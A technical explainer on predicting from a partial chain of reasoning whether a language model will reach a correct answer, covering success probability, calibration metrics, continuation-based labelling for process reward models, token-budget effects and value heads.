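# Predicting whether a chain of reasoning will end in a correct answer before it is finished

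## What a forecast from partial reasoning estimates

A large language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software running it draws one. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. These steps can take a few lines for a school arithmetic problem, while *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a length of around 128,000 tokens for hard mathematics questions.

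A *trace* is the full text of the reasoning, including the final answer. A *prefix* is the question plus the part of the trace written so far. The *policy* is the model that writes the trace, along with its sampling settings and its token budget (the cap on how much it may write). The policy samples each token randomly, so one prefix has many possible continuations, and usually some end in a correct answer and others in a wrong one. A forecast from partial reasoning estimates how likely the policy is to reach a correct answer from a given prefix.

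The most obvious use of a forecast is to save compute by stopping a trace early when it has almost no chance of success. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, use the forecast to decide how many further attempts to make at a problem. They also mention abstaining when the chance of success looks low, and monitoring a model's output as it appears. Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, add choosing which traces to send for review. Forecasts can also help with training. In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the only reward arrives at the end, so the trainer needs a way to tell which of several thousand tokens contributed to it. The change in the chance of success across a token is a natural measure of that token's credit, and Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) use this measure in *TPPO*.

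Predicting correctness from partial reasoning is older than today's reasoning models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and trained a second model, a verifier, to judge solutions written by a fine-tuned GPT-3. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem and labelled each one right or wrong by its final answer alone. The verifier had to predict that label after every token of the solution, which made it what they call a "token-level value function", and later work estimates essentially the same function.

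### The success probability

Write $s_t$ for the prefix after $t$ tokens and $\pi$ for the policy. Let $R = 1$ if a checker accepts the final answer and $R = 0$ otherwise. The target is

$$V(s_t) = \Pr(R = 1 \mid s_t, \pi),$$

the *success probability*, or *value*, of the prefix. Bachmann and colleagues call the same quantity the "potential" of a partial chain of thought.

You can't determine $V$ from a single trace, because its outcome is either 0 or 1. But the mean of a set of zeros and ones is the number with the smallest average squared error against them, and $V$ is the mean outcome over all continuations of a prefix. So $V$ is still the ideal output for a predictor that learns only from whether final answers are right or wrong.

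A forecast is uncertain both because the policy samples at random and because the predictor has limited information. $V$ itself reflects only the randomness in sampling. At temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, the continuation is fixed and $V$ is exactly 0 or 1, although finding out which may require generating the continuation. A monitor that sees only a few features of the prefix can at best report the average of $V$ over all prefixes that share those features. Song and colleagues adopt this version of the target, conditioning on the observations a monitor extracts from the text so far.

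The probability that a partial chain of reasoning will lead to a correct answer depends on which model continues it. The first fifth of a trace by Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, has one chance of success if that model continues and another if Qwen3-0.6B, about a fiftieth of the size, takes over. Bachmann and colleagues tested such handovers on problems from AIME, an American competition exam. Given as little as 20% of the larger model's trace, the small model began to solve problems it had previously failed to solve, so the partial trace evidently contains something another model can use.

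Which steps count as progress also depends on the policy. In one of their examples, a small Qwen2.5 model works on a question about a woman's walking speed. Setting up the equations and solving for the speed barely raises its chance of success. The chance rises much more when the model substitutes that speed back into an earlier equation, which most people would consider the easy part. The model could already do the algebra reliably, but its attempts tended to go wrong at the substitution. A predictor based on human standards of difficulty would give wrong estimates for this trace. A related problem affects predictors that receive only the question and the text, with no information about which policy will continue. Park and colleagues offer this as one reason that such predictors often overestimate the chance of success.

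The token budget matters for the same reason. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) expresses the chance of a correct completion under a token cap as the chance of finishing multiplied by the chance of being correct given that the trace finishes. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, on 1,319 GSM8K problems with a cap of 512 tokens, 99.0% of the responses that ended on their own were correct, compared with 31.8% of those that hit the cap. Part of that gap arises because easy problems need fewer tokens, so it overstates the effect of truncation on any given problem. Even so, a prefix with sound reasoning can have a low $V$ if the remaining budget is too small to finish.

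A rising success rate can therefore mean either that the reasoning has made progress or that the remaining work now fits within the token limit. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tries to separate these explanations for two small open models, Gemma 4 E4B and Ministral 3 3B. The experiment cuts each trace at points between 16 and 8,192 tokens and samples four continuations from each cut, allowing each 1,024 further tokens of reasoning. It then compares the solve rate with that of attempts from scratch at the same total token budget, and attributes only the difference to the prefix's content.

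### Valid steps and provisional answers

People often confuse $V$ with two related quantities. One is whether the steps so far are valid, and the other is whether the answer the model would give now is correct.

Validity depends on the text already written, whereas $V$ depends on what will happen next. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) argues that a process reward model (PRM), a separate model that scores each step of a solution, should judge whether the current step is correct, while a value model estimates the chance of eventually reaching the right answer. In practice, many PRMs learn from labels based on that chance, so a model called a PRM may estimate either quantity.

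The choice of label measurably affects performance. Zhang and colleagues trained one 7B PRM on about 860,000 solutions with labels from sampled continuations, and another on about 264,000 solutions with human judgements of each step. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution, the model trained on human labels had an F1 score (which balances catching errors against passing sound solutions) of 56.5, and the other scored 40.1, a difference that is hard to attribute to noise. When the task was to pick the best of eight complete solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the model trained on sampled continuations did slightly better, with an average accuracy of 65.9% compared with 64.9%.

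$V$ can stay high after a flawed step if the policy is good at recovering from errors. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors into the reasoning of four open models and let them continue. Qwen3-4B recovered within its reasoning on 42.7% of the GSM8K problems and 81.9% of those from MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family often reached a wrong conclusion in their reasoning but then gave the right final answer. In one case the inserted line was 3 + 4 = 6, the reasoning carried the error through to a conclusion of 20 dollars, and the model then gave the correct answer of 18 dollars. This pattern accounted for between 55% and 78% of GSM8K cases across the three model sizes, so the average $V$ over those problems just after the inserted error was at least that high.

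Inserted errors are probably easier to shake off than the model's own. When Phan and colleagues looked at ordinary traces, a wrong conclusion in the reasoning followed by a right answer occurred at most 1.9% of the time. (That figure says nothing about slips that a model catches midway, before it reaches a conclusion.)

The chance of success can also fall without any error. Bachmann and colleagues describe an optimisation problem in which Qwen2.5-7B uses the standard inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The inequality is true and the step is legitimate, so a perfect step checker would not flag it, but the resulting bound is too loose to solve the problem. The chance of success drops sharply because most continuations from that point never recover.

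This confusion already appears in Cobbe and colleagues' 2021 paper. One of their examples is a solution with a right answer and a faulty explanation, which their verifier scored low. They count the low score as a false negative but also remark that it was correct. Both descriptions are accurate, because the first refers to the label the verifier learned from and the second to the validity of the steps.

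Measuring the second neighbour, the correctness of the current answer, requires getting the model to answer before it finishes reasoning. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the reasoning after each sentence, insert the marker that closes it and the opening words of an answer, and record the *forced answer* that the model produces. For Qwen3-4B, averaged over multiple-choice questions, numeric problems, search queries and tool selection, the forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. The model generated an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. The correctness of the forced answer therefore often matches that of the final answer, but the two can differ when the answer changes later.

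Yet the two can differ in either direction. A trace can give a correct forced answer partway through and still end with a wrong one. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) sampled eight traces on each of 367 problems from a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and found this in 100 of the 2,936 traces (3.4%), which had the right answer at an early checkpoint. Using more checkpoints would raise the count by catching more short-lived right answers. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the term "reasoning collapse" for cases where the trace passes a correct answer and never returns to it. In the other direction, *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) describes models that give the same wrong trial answer for several steps while they are still exploring, and then finish correctly.

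The chance that a forced answer is correct is the expected accuracy of stopping now, while $V$ is the expected accuracy of letting the policy continue. On a hard problem with no reasoning written yet, the forced answer's chance may be close to zero while $V$ is 0.7. Near the end of a trace, the forced answer's chance can be slightly higher than $V$ if further checking is more likely to overturn a right answer than to fix a wrong one. *Step Potential Advantage Estimation* (2026) reports such a case, in which closing the reasoning as soon as a probing score passed a threshold raised accuracy from 46.04% to 48.44%.

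### How an ideal forecast moves

Forecasts that equaled $V$ exactly at every prefix would still change as the text grew, but under tight constraints. For example, suppose $V = 0.5$ at some prefix and the policy can take one of two steps next. It takes step A with probability 0.4, which raises the value to 0.8, or step B with probability 0.6, which lowers it to 0.3.

The average of the next values is $0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.32 + 0.18 = 0.5$, exactly where the forecast started. This always happens. For any set of possible next pieces of text $a$,

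$$\sum_a \Pr(a \mid s_t)\, V(s_t, a) = \sum_a \Pr(a, R = 1 \mid s_t) = V(s_t).$$

The first equality is the definition of conditional probability. The second holds because exactly one of the pieces $a$ must come next. A process whose expected next value equals its present value is a *martingale*. Intuitively, the present forecast would already include any expected rise.

The second rule gives the size of each move. By Bayes' theorem,

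$$V(s_t, a) = \frac{V(s_t)\Pr(a \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a \mid s_t)}, \qquad 1 - V(s_t, a) = \frac{(1 - V(s_t))\Pr(a \mid s_t, R=0)}{\Pr(a \mid s_t)}.$$

Dividing the first equation by the second removes the common denominator and leaves odds on each side. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log\frac{V(s_t,a)}{1-V(s_t,a)} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{\Pr(a \mid s_t, R=1)}{\Pr(a \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

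New text changes the log-odds of success by the log of a likelihood ratio, which is the text's frequency in traces that will succeed divided by its frequency in traces that will fail. In the example, step A occurs in $0.4 \times 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.64$ of the successful continuations and $0.4 \times 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.16$ of the failing ones. The ratio is 4, so even odds become 4 to 1, a probability of 0.8. For step B the ratio is 0.36/0.84, or 3/7, so even odds become 3 to 7, a probability of 0.3. Text that is equally common in both groups does not change the forecast, however impressive it looks. Wang and colleagues derive this update for single tokens and use it to build a value predictor that adds up log-odds along the trace.

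Neither rule limits how far the forecast can jump. Wang and colleagues examined a trace in which Qwen3-8B-Base correctly works out that $\sin^2 x = 0$ in a certain case, then asserts that the only solution is $x = 0$. Their estimate of $V$, from 128 sampled continuations at each point, falls by 0.992 at that claim, because nearly every continuation succeeded before it and nearly none did after. The martingale rule does imply that such a drop was unlikely beforehand. $V$ was near 1 and must equal its average over the possible next steps, weighted by their probabilities, so the chance of that bad step was on the order of one in a hundred.

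By the martingale rule, the average of a calibrated forecast over all traces on a set of problems should be the same after 500 tokens as after 5,000, if traces that have already ended are counted at their actual outcome, 0 or 1. This gives a test of calibration. If the average rises, the forecasts are too low early, too high late, or both. The comparison has to use token counts fixed in advance, because we can identify a position such as "halfway through the trace" only after the trace has ended, and the final length may help predict success.

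Looking only at successful traces raises the expected next value. In the example, 64% of them pass through A and 36% through B, so their average next value is $0.64 \times 0.8 + 0.36 \times 0.3 = 0.62$. For failing traces it is 0.38. Bachmann and colleagues prove the general version: among traces that end correctly, the average potential never falls from one token to the next. They also find that individual correct traces are erratic. On AIME 2024, across six models from the Qwen and Llama families, only 15% to 45% of correct traces counted as monotonic. This finding is compatible with the proposition, although they present it as going against it, because the proposition constrains only the average and the potential can still fall within a single trace. Cobbe and colleagues noticed their verifier growing steadily more confident along a correct solution and suspected a quirk of its training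 data. That may be right, but a perfect forecast would also rise along correct solutions, on average.

All of this assumes that one policy writes the text under one total budget. If an experimenter inserts an error, $V$ can drop with no compensating chance of a rise. If the policy gets a fresh 1,024 tokens at each cut point, the total budget is larger at later cut points, so the measured success rate can drift upward even when the text doesn't help.

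### Scoring a forecast

Real forecasters do not know $V$, so researchers score them against outcomes. Three measures dominate.

**AUROC** (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen correct trace gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. It depends only on the order of the scores. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

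**The Brier score** is the mean squared difference between forecast $p_i$ and outcome $y_i$, where $y_i$ is 0 or 1:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. For a single prefix with success probability $V$, the expected score is $(p - V)^2 + V(1 - V)$. The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is randomness that no forecaster can remove at that point, so even a perfect forecaster usually scores above zero. In the example, the best possible expected score is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ before the step and $0.4 \times (0.8 \times 0.2) + 0.6 \times (0.3 \times 0.7) = 0.19$ after it. The drop of 0.06 equals the variance of the value of $V$ after the step, so a step that never changes $V$ doesn't improve the score.

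**Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts the forecasts into bins, compares the average forecast $\bar p_b$ in each bin with the observed success rate $\bar y_b$, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $n$ forecasts:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\lvert \bar p_b - \bar y_b \rvert.$$

It measures *calibration*: whether, among the traces given a 70% chance, about 70% succeed.

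A forecaster can rank well and be badly calibrated, or the other way round. Here are three forecasters for the example, scored just after the step over a very large number of traces, with bins narrow enough to keep different forecasts apart:

| Forecaster | Forecast after A | Forecast after B | AUROC | Brier | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Overconfident | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
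| Constant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |

The overconfident forecaster and the exact one both rank A above B, so their AUROCs are identical. Park and colleagues point out that any transformation that preserves order leaves AUROC unchanged. The constant forecaster reports the overall success rate every time, so its ECE is zero, although it does not distinguish a promising trace from a failing one. The Brier score penalizes both faults but combines them into one number, and here it gives the overconfident forecaster a worse score than the constant one.

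Which fault matters depends on how the forecast is used. Choosing the better of two partial traces requires only their ranking, but deciding how many continuations to sample requires the probability itself. If independent continuations each succeed with probability $p$, a 95% chance of at least one correct answer requires at least $\log(0.05)/\log(1-p)$ of them. Park and colleagues use this rule to set sampling budgets. After step B, the true probability is 0.3, so nine continuations are needed. Using the overconfident forecast of 0.65 gives only three, which would include a correct answer just 66% of the time.

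Experiments show the same separation. Song and colleagues tested a tracker that updates its belief from a single confidence score, using nine combinations of open model and mathematics benchmark. Its Brier score was better than a moving average's in all nine, but its AUROC was lower than the best simple baseline's in eight. The two measures diverged most for a 14B model on AIME 2025, where the Brier score improved by 0.182 while the AUROC was 0.107 below the baseline.

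## Measuring a prefix by running the model from it

The direct way to estimate a prefix's success probability, $V$, is to run the policy from it many times. You cut the trace at the chosen point, sample $N$ continuations, and count the number $K$ whose final answer matches the known one. The estimate is $K/N$. Researchers train and test most other predictors against this fraction or a substitute that takes less compute, so errors in the fraction affect those predictors' results.

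The continuations have to come from the policy being measured, with the same sampling settings and only the remaining token budget. If the cap is 16,384 tokens and the reasoning so far has used 4,000, each continuation gets 12,384. A continuation that runs out of tokens before it reaches an answer counts as a failure. Using another model or a different token allowance gives a sound estimate of a different quantity.

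Each continuation succeeds with probability $V$, independently of the others, so the standard error (the typical size of the estimate's error) is

$$\sqrt{\frac{V(1-V)}{N}}.$$

The standard error is largest at $V = 0.5$, where it is 0.25 for four continuations, 0.18 for eight and 0.125 for sixteen. Reducing it to 0.05 takes 100 continuations. The $\sin^2 x = 0$ example used 128 per point, which keeps the standard error below 0.045, far smaller than the drop of 0.992. Few people have the compute to do that for a whole dataset. Running just eight continuations after every step of a 20-step solution uses about 76 times as many tokens as the solution, if the steps are equally long and the continuations are about as long as the text they replace.

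Small samples easily produce false discoveries. With four continuations, a prefix whose true chance of success is 0.5 gives three or more successes 31% of the time. If you measure ten cuts along a trace where that chance stays at 0.5, at least one cut will give three or more successes 98% of the time.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* dealt with this by running four more continuations from each of 148 prefixes where the first four had given mixed results. Of these prefixes, 55 ended with at most two successes in eight, 55 with three to five, and 38 with at least six. The second batch on its own was mixed for 58% of them. Many prefixes therefore seem to have intermediate values, at least for the two small models in that experiment, which matters for any method that treats a prefix as either sound or unrecoverable.

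### Turning outcomes into labels

In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) used sampled continuations to label solution steps without human annotators. They collected about 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to MATH problems from 7B and 13B models, then had LLemma, a 7B model, finish each solution eight times from every step. The labels therefore estimate LLemma's chance of success rather than that of the models that wrote the solutions.

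They considered two ways to use the counts. A *soft label* is the fraction of continuations that succeed. A *hard label* is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, so it is 1 with probability $1 - (1-V)^N$. The table shows the effect for a few values of $V$.

| True $V$ | Hard label positive, $N=4$ | Hard label positive, $N=8$ | Hard label positive, $N=16$ | Standard error of soft label, $N=8$ |
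|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8% | 15% | 28% | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 34% | 57% | 81% | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 94% | 99.7% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0.11 |

With eight continuations, a prefix with a 10% chance of success gets a positive hard label 57% of the time, and prefixes with a 50% or 90% chance get one almost always. More continuations improve the soft label but make the hard label less useful, because with enough of them any prefix with a nonzero chance of success gets a positive hard label.

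*Math-Shepherd* reports signs of this in a comparison with 160 GSM8K steps labelled by hand. Hard labels from a 70B Llama 2 model matched the human labels 86% of the time with four continuations and less often with more, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human labels. The paper still used hard labels for training, because they fit an ordinary language-modelling setup, and found no substantial difference in performance between verifiers trained on hard and soft labels.

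Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, did find a difference. On a small test set of steps from MATH solutions, a PRM trained on soft labels correctly judged 70.1% of steps, compared with 63.3% for one trained on hard labels. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because *Math-Shepherd* used its verifiers to pick among complete solutions, where errors on individual steps may partly cancel out.

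A soft label still omits the number of attempts, so 2 successes out of 4 and 8 out of 16 both give 0.5. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains a PRM on both $K$ and $N$. The PRM outputs a probability distribution over $V$, specified by a mean and a concentration (how tightly the distribution clusters around the mean), and training maximizes the probability of seeing $K$ successes in $N$ attempts. Across four base models that read both images and text, this improved accuracy in choosing among 16 solutions to mathematics problems by an average of 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over a PRM trained on $K/N$.

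The labels may not account for all of that gain, because the selection rule also penalizes solutions with many uncertain steps. Up to sign and a constant, the ordinary training loss, cross-entropy against $K/N$, is $1/N$ times the binomial log-likelihood of the count. Its optimum is therefore already $V$, and the count-based loss adds only the concentration.

The labeling method that takes the least compute needs no extra continuations. It copies the outcome of the one trace you have to every prefix of that trace, as Cobbe and colleagues did for their 2021 verifier. Each copied label is an estimate with $N = 1$ and reflects the policy that wrote the trace. A predictor can still learn $V$ from enough such labels.

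The outcome of one rollout is a poor reference value for an individual prefix. If two prefixes have values of 0.6 and 0.4, one rollout from each puts them in the right order 36% of the time and in the wrong order 16% of the time, and the rest are ties. Eight rollouts from each give the right order 72% of the time, and 32 give it about 93% of the time.

When every prefix in a trace is labeled with the trace's final outcome, the errors in those labels are also correlated. Suppose a trace has a value of 0.9 for 3,000 tokens and then fails, as one in ten such traces will. All 3,000 positions get the label 0, so a predictor that correctly gave 0.9 throughout is scored as badly wrong 3,000 times. A test on thousands of prefixes from a few dozen traces therefore provides much less information than a test on the same number of prefixes from separate traces.

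### Searching for the first error

In OmegaPRM, Luo and colleagues use a binary search to label solutions with fewer continuations. They start with a solution that has a wrong final answer and sample eight continuations from its midpoint. If any of them reaches the correct answer, they assume the first half is sound and look for the error in the second half; otherwise, they look in the first half. For a solution in 16 pieces, this takes four rounds and 32 continuations, whereas labelling every piece would take 128.

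OmegaPRM also keeps the continuations and searches the failed ones, favouring those that went wrong after a prefix with a high success rate. With the same compute, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels this way, compared with 200,000 by labelling every step.

*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the usual convention of marking all steps before the first error as correct and all steps after it as incorrect, once the search has found that error. This works if $V$ is well above zero before the error and exactly zero after it. But a valid prefix with $V = 0.1$ produces no success in eight continuations 43% of the time. The search then moves into the wrong half and never returns to the other one. If the policy can recover from the error, the search may instead move past it.

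*It's the Problem, Not the Path* treats its many intermediate values as evidence against binary search, but only those around 0.1 cause trouble. At a value of 0.5, eight continuations will almost always include a success.

Later work has mostly tried to make such labels agree better with human judgements of each step. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared hard labels with the human labels in PRM800K, a collection of annotated solutions to competition problems. With seven Qwen2.5 models generating the continuations, agreement ranged from 61% to 67%, and the 32B model did no better than the 1.5B models specialized for mathematics. Disagreements can arise because the model corrects a wrong step later or fails after a correct one. *SCAN* (2025) attributes label noise mainly to the limitations of the model writing the continuations.

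Xie and colleagues address the first kind by having a language model read the successful continuations. If a later step explicitly corrects the step being evaluated, they count that continuation as a failure. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised agreement from 61.0% to as much as 71.0%.

The correction helps with finding invalid steps, but it makes the labels worse for forecasting because it hides the policy's ability to recover.

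### Breakthroughs that come from the token budget

The token limit on continuations can make the measured success rate jump partway through a trace, even if the model had no key insight there. Suppose a routine solution takes 3,000 tokens and each continuation may use 1,024. If the trace is cut at token 1,024, the model fails because it still needs 1,976 tokens. If the cut is at token 2,048, it needs only 952, so it succeeds. The measured rate rises from near 0 to near 1 between the two cuts, although the text between them is routine.

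*It's the Problem, Not the Path* found this effect in Ministral 3 3B on MATH problems. Several traces seemed to contain a clear breakthrough midway when continuations were limited to 1,024 tokens. With the limit raised to 4,096, the model solved the same problems from prefixes only 16 tokens long.

The experiment's comparison with fresh attempts is meant to catch such cases. Write $R(C)$ for the success rate of an attempt from scratch with $C$ tokens, and $\hat p(t; B)$ for the success rate of continuations of up to $B$ tokens from a cut at token $t$. The advantage of the prefix is

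$$\text{adv}(t) = \hat p(t; B) - R(t + B),$$

so both sides have the same total number of tokens. The fresh attempts had budgets of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, with four attempts at each, and the experiment interpolated between them.

A prefix counted as having value of its own if at least 75% of its continuations succeeded, its advantage was at least 0.5, and fewer than 75% of fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens succeeded. Only one of the 178 combinations of problem and model met this standard, with a Gemma 4 E4B trace that had an advantage of 0.75 at token 896.

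That count makes such prefixes look somewhat rarer than they are. In 84 of the 178 cases the model never solved the problem reliably, and in 43 it did so almost from the first token, so neither group could have had a breakthrough midway. One in the remaining 51 is a fairer rate, though still low. That one case doesn't prove that a restart could never have solved the problem, because the rule only considered restarts of up to 4,096 tokens, with four attempts at each budget.

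A prefix can be worth keeping even if a restart could eventually replace it. The experiment compared continuing the prefix with restarting on 13 Ministral traces in which the success rate became high only at the last cut. In nine of them, the two could be compared at exactly equal total tokens, and continuing did better in all nine, with a median advantage of 0.31. An equal comparison for the other four would have needed restarts of 9,216 tokens, which the experiment didn't include. Continuing did better than restarts of 8,192 tokens in two of those four and tied in the other two.

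These 13 traces were chosen because their prefixes had done well, which biases the comparison in the prefixes' favour. Nine wins out of nine is still hard to explain by selection alone. However, the longest restarts reached a 75% success rate on 11 of the 13 problems, so for this model the prefix mostly represented work that a fresh attempt could redo by running longer.

The two models failed for different reasons. On the 49 problems added after the rules were set, excluding those solved almost immediately, the share that Ministral solved from scratch rose from 0% with 1,024 tokens to 79% with 8,192, while Gemma's share stayed between 10% and 12%. More tokens would therefore have fixed most of Ministral's failures but few of Gemma's. Both models were compressed to 4 bits, and each problem had only one original trace, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

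A forecaster can avoid the artefact by fixing the total token budget and giving each continuation only the tokens the prefix has not used. In the example above, a total cap of 16,384 tokens leaves room to finish the 3,000-token solution from every cut, so the jump disappears.

### Measurements that need no answer key

All of these labels require a known correct answer. Without one, you can still run the model repeatedly from a prefix, but that mainly measures how consistently it reaches the same answer.

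Agreement between continuations shows the difficulty. If a share $V$ of the continuations give the right answer and a share $q_j$ give the $j$-th wrong answer, two continuations agree with probability

$$V^2 + \sum_j q_j^2.$$

Agreement between continuations can predict correctness only if models tend to agree more on right answers than on wrong ones, which has to be tested by experiment. Suppose there are only two candidate answers. If 90% of continuations give the right one, two sampled at random agree with probability $0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82$. If 90% give the wrong one, the probability is also 0.82.

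#### Forced answers

The practice of recording a forced answer after every sentence goes back to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), by Lanham, Chen and colleagues, who wanted to know whether the written reasoning influences the answer. If the model gives the same answer after a few sentences as it does at the end, the rest of the reasoning may explain a decision it had already made.

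How early the answer settles depends heavily on the task. Datta and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B changed its answer on 32% of queries overall. It kept the same answer throughout in 97.7% of traces when choosing a tool, but in only 19.4% on numeric mathematics problems. On those problems, GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, kept the same answer in 9.9% of traces at its high reasoning setting.

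Many of the changes are brief. On the numeric problems, Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed 7.15 times per trace on average, but only 1.64 times once Datta and colleagues ignored answers that didn't persist for several sentences. Some of the brief changes may come from the measurement, which interrupts the model mid-argument and, for numeric problems, records only the most likely next token.

Even so, the model wrote an average of 847 tokens after its answer last changed, or 43% of its reasoning. On three harder benchmarks, including AIME 2026, the share ranged from about 32% to 67%. You can locate the last change only once the trace is complete, so these figures are an upper limit on what early stopping could save without changing the answer.

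These measurements don't use the correct answer. A model that settles on a wrong answer after two sentences produces the same flat record as one that settles on the right answer, and models are sometimes confident in a wrong answer early on. A stable forced answer is therefore good evidence of the model's final answer, but weaker evidence that the answer will be correct.

#### Answers from several cuts

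Another approach is to resume the model's reasoning from several points in one trace and take the most common final answer. Hammoud and colleagues (2025) used a version of this that improved accuracy on AIME 2024 by 13 percentage points over the trace's own final answer, but it used many more tokens than the single trace. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) found that it did not consistently beat a majority vote over independent traces when both used the same number of tokens. One likely reason is that continuations of the same trace share its early text, so a mistake there can affect all of them.

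Agreement between the openings of different traces can also be misleading. Another method that Iwase and colleagues review groups traces by their first 256 tokens and completes only the largest group. In some settings it used up to 60% fewer tokens at equal accuracy, but on AIME 2025 accuracy fell from 76.7% to 66.7%.

#### Regenerating the end of a trace

Iwase and colleagues' own method, *prefix consistency*, tests each trace separately. They take a finished trace, discard the last quarter, let the model write a new ending, and check whether the same answer returns. They tried this with five open models on three mathematics competitions and a set of olympiad-style science problems. Right answers returned more often than wrong ones in all 20 combinations, although the gap varied a lot:

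| Model and benchmark | Right answers that returned | Wrong answers that returned | Within-problem AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 30B, Brumo 2025 | 75.6% | 15.3% | 0.801 |
| Ministral 3 14B, AIME 2025 | 77.3% | 26.1% | 0.756 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 66.0% | 22.3% | 0.719 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 95.5% | 61.7% | 0.669 |
| Nemotron 2 9B, FrontierScience-Olympiad | 45.0% | 37.5% | 0.537 |

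The last column compares only attempts at the same problem, so a score gets no advantage from separating easy problems from hard ones. With a single regeneration, the score has two possible values, and the AUROC is 0.5 plus half the gap between the two return rates. Prefix consistency had the highest AUROC of six signals in 15 of the 20 combinations. The other five included the model's token probabilities and its rating of its answer, and most of them don't require writing a new ending.

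When the first answer was right, a return means the new ending also succeeded, so the first column is the average probability of success at the cut among traces that ended correctly. When the first answer was wrong, the return rate measures how often the prefix leads to that same wrong answer.

How much a returning answer tells you therefore depends on how sticky the wrong answers are. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, a return multiplies the odds of correctness by $95.5/61.7 \approx 1.5$, while a failure to return multiplies them by $4.5/38.3 \approx 0.12$. Starting from even odds, the probability rises to only 61% in the first case but falls to 11% in the second. For this model, a changed answer is a much stronger warning than a repeated one is a reassurance. (These figures use averages over problems with both right and wrong attempts, so the numbers for any one problem will differ.)

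Even a modest gap can help when combining many attempts. Suppose a problem has one right and one wrong candidate answer, and a share $\pi$ of first attempts are right. If the regenerated answer differs from the original, the pair contributes one vote to each candidate and the votes cancel. Only repeated answers matter, so with enough attempts the right answer wins when

$$\pi\, r_C > (1 - \pi)\, r_W, \quad \text{or} \quad \pi > \frac{r_W}{r_C + r_W},$$

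where $r_C$ and $r_W$ are the return rates for right and wrong answers. With GPT-OSS-120B's averages on the science problems, the threshold is about 25%, while an ordinary majority vote needs more than 50%. Across the 20 combinations, voting weighted in this way matched the best accuracy of ordinary voting with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens.

The method requires access to the full reasoning, which the providers of many commercial models hide. It also works less well on harder problems. Iwase and colleagues found that the return rate for right answers falls as a problem gets harder for the model, while the rate for wrong answers changes much less, so the gap between the two rates narrows on the problems the model most often gets wrong.

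## Value heads trained alongside the model

Sampling continuations at every token of a long trace would take far too much compute. The usual alternative is to train a network to estimate $V$ directly. This network is a language model with one extra output, a *value head*, which produces a single number at each token as the estimate for the prefix ending there. In reinforcement learning, the whole network is called a *critic*.

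At position $t$, a language model computes a vector $h_t$ from all the text so far. The output layer turns this vector into probabilities for the next token, and a value head computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, $v_t = w^\top h_t$. Because $h_t$ doesn't depend on later text, one pass over a finished trace gives a valid estimate for every prefix.

Cobbe and colleagues kept the normal output layer in their 2021 verifier. They reserved one special token and used the model's score for it, shifted and scaled by two learned numbers, as the estimate. The network could therefore also keep training on ordinary text prediction, which made it a better verifier. Critics in reinforcement learning usually have a new output layer, and most are separate networks that start as copies of the policy. These separate networks take a lot of memory. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025) report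 in *VinePPO* that a 7B critic and its optimizer need 112 GB.

### One outcome for every prefix

The standard loss for a trace of $T$ tokens with outcome $R$ is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(v_t - R)^2.$$

The training targets are the copied labels described earlier, which are 1 for every prefix of a successful trace and 0 for every prefix of a failed one. In the $\sin^2 x = 0$ trace, the target is the same before and after the false claim, although $V$ falls by 0.992 at that claim.

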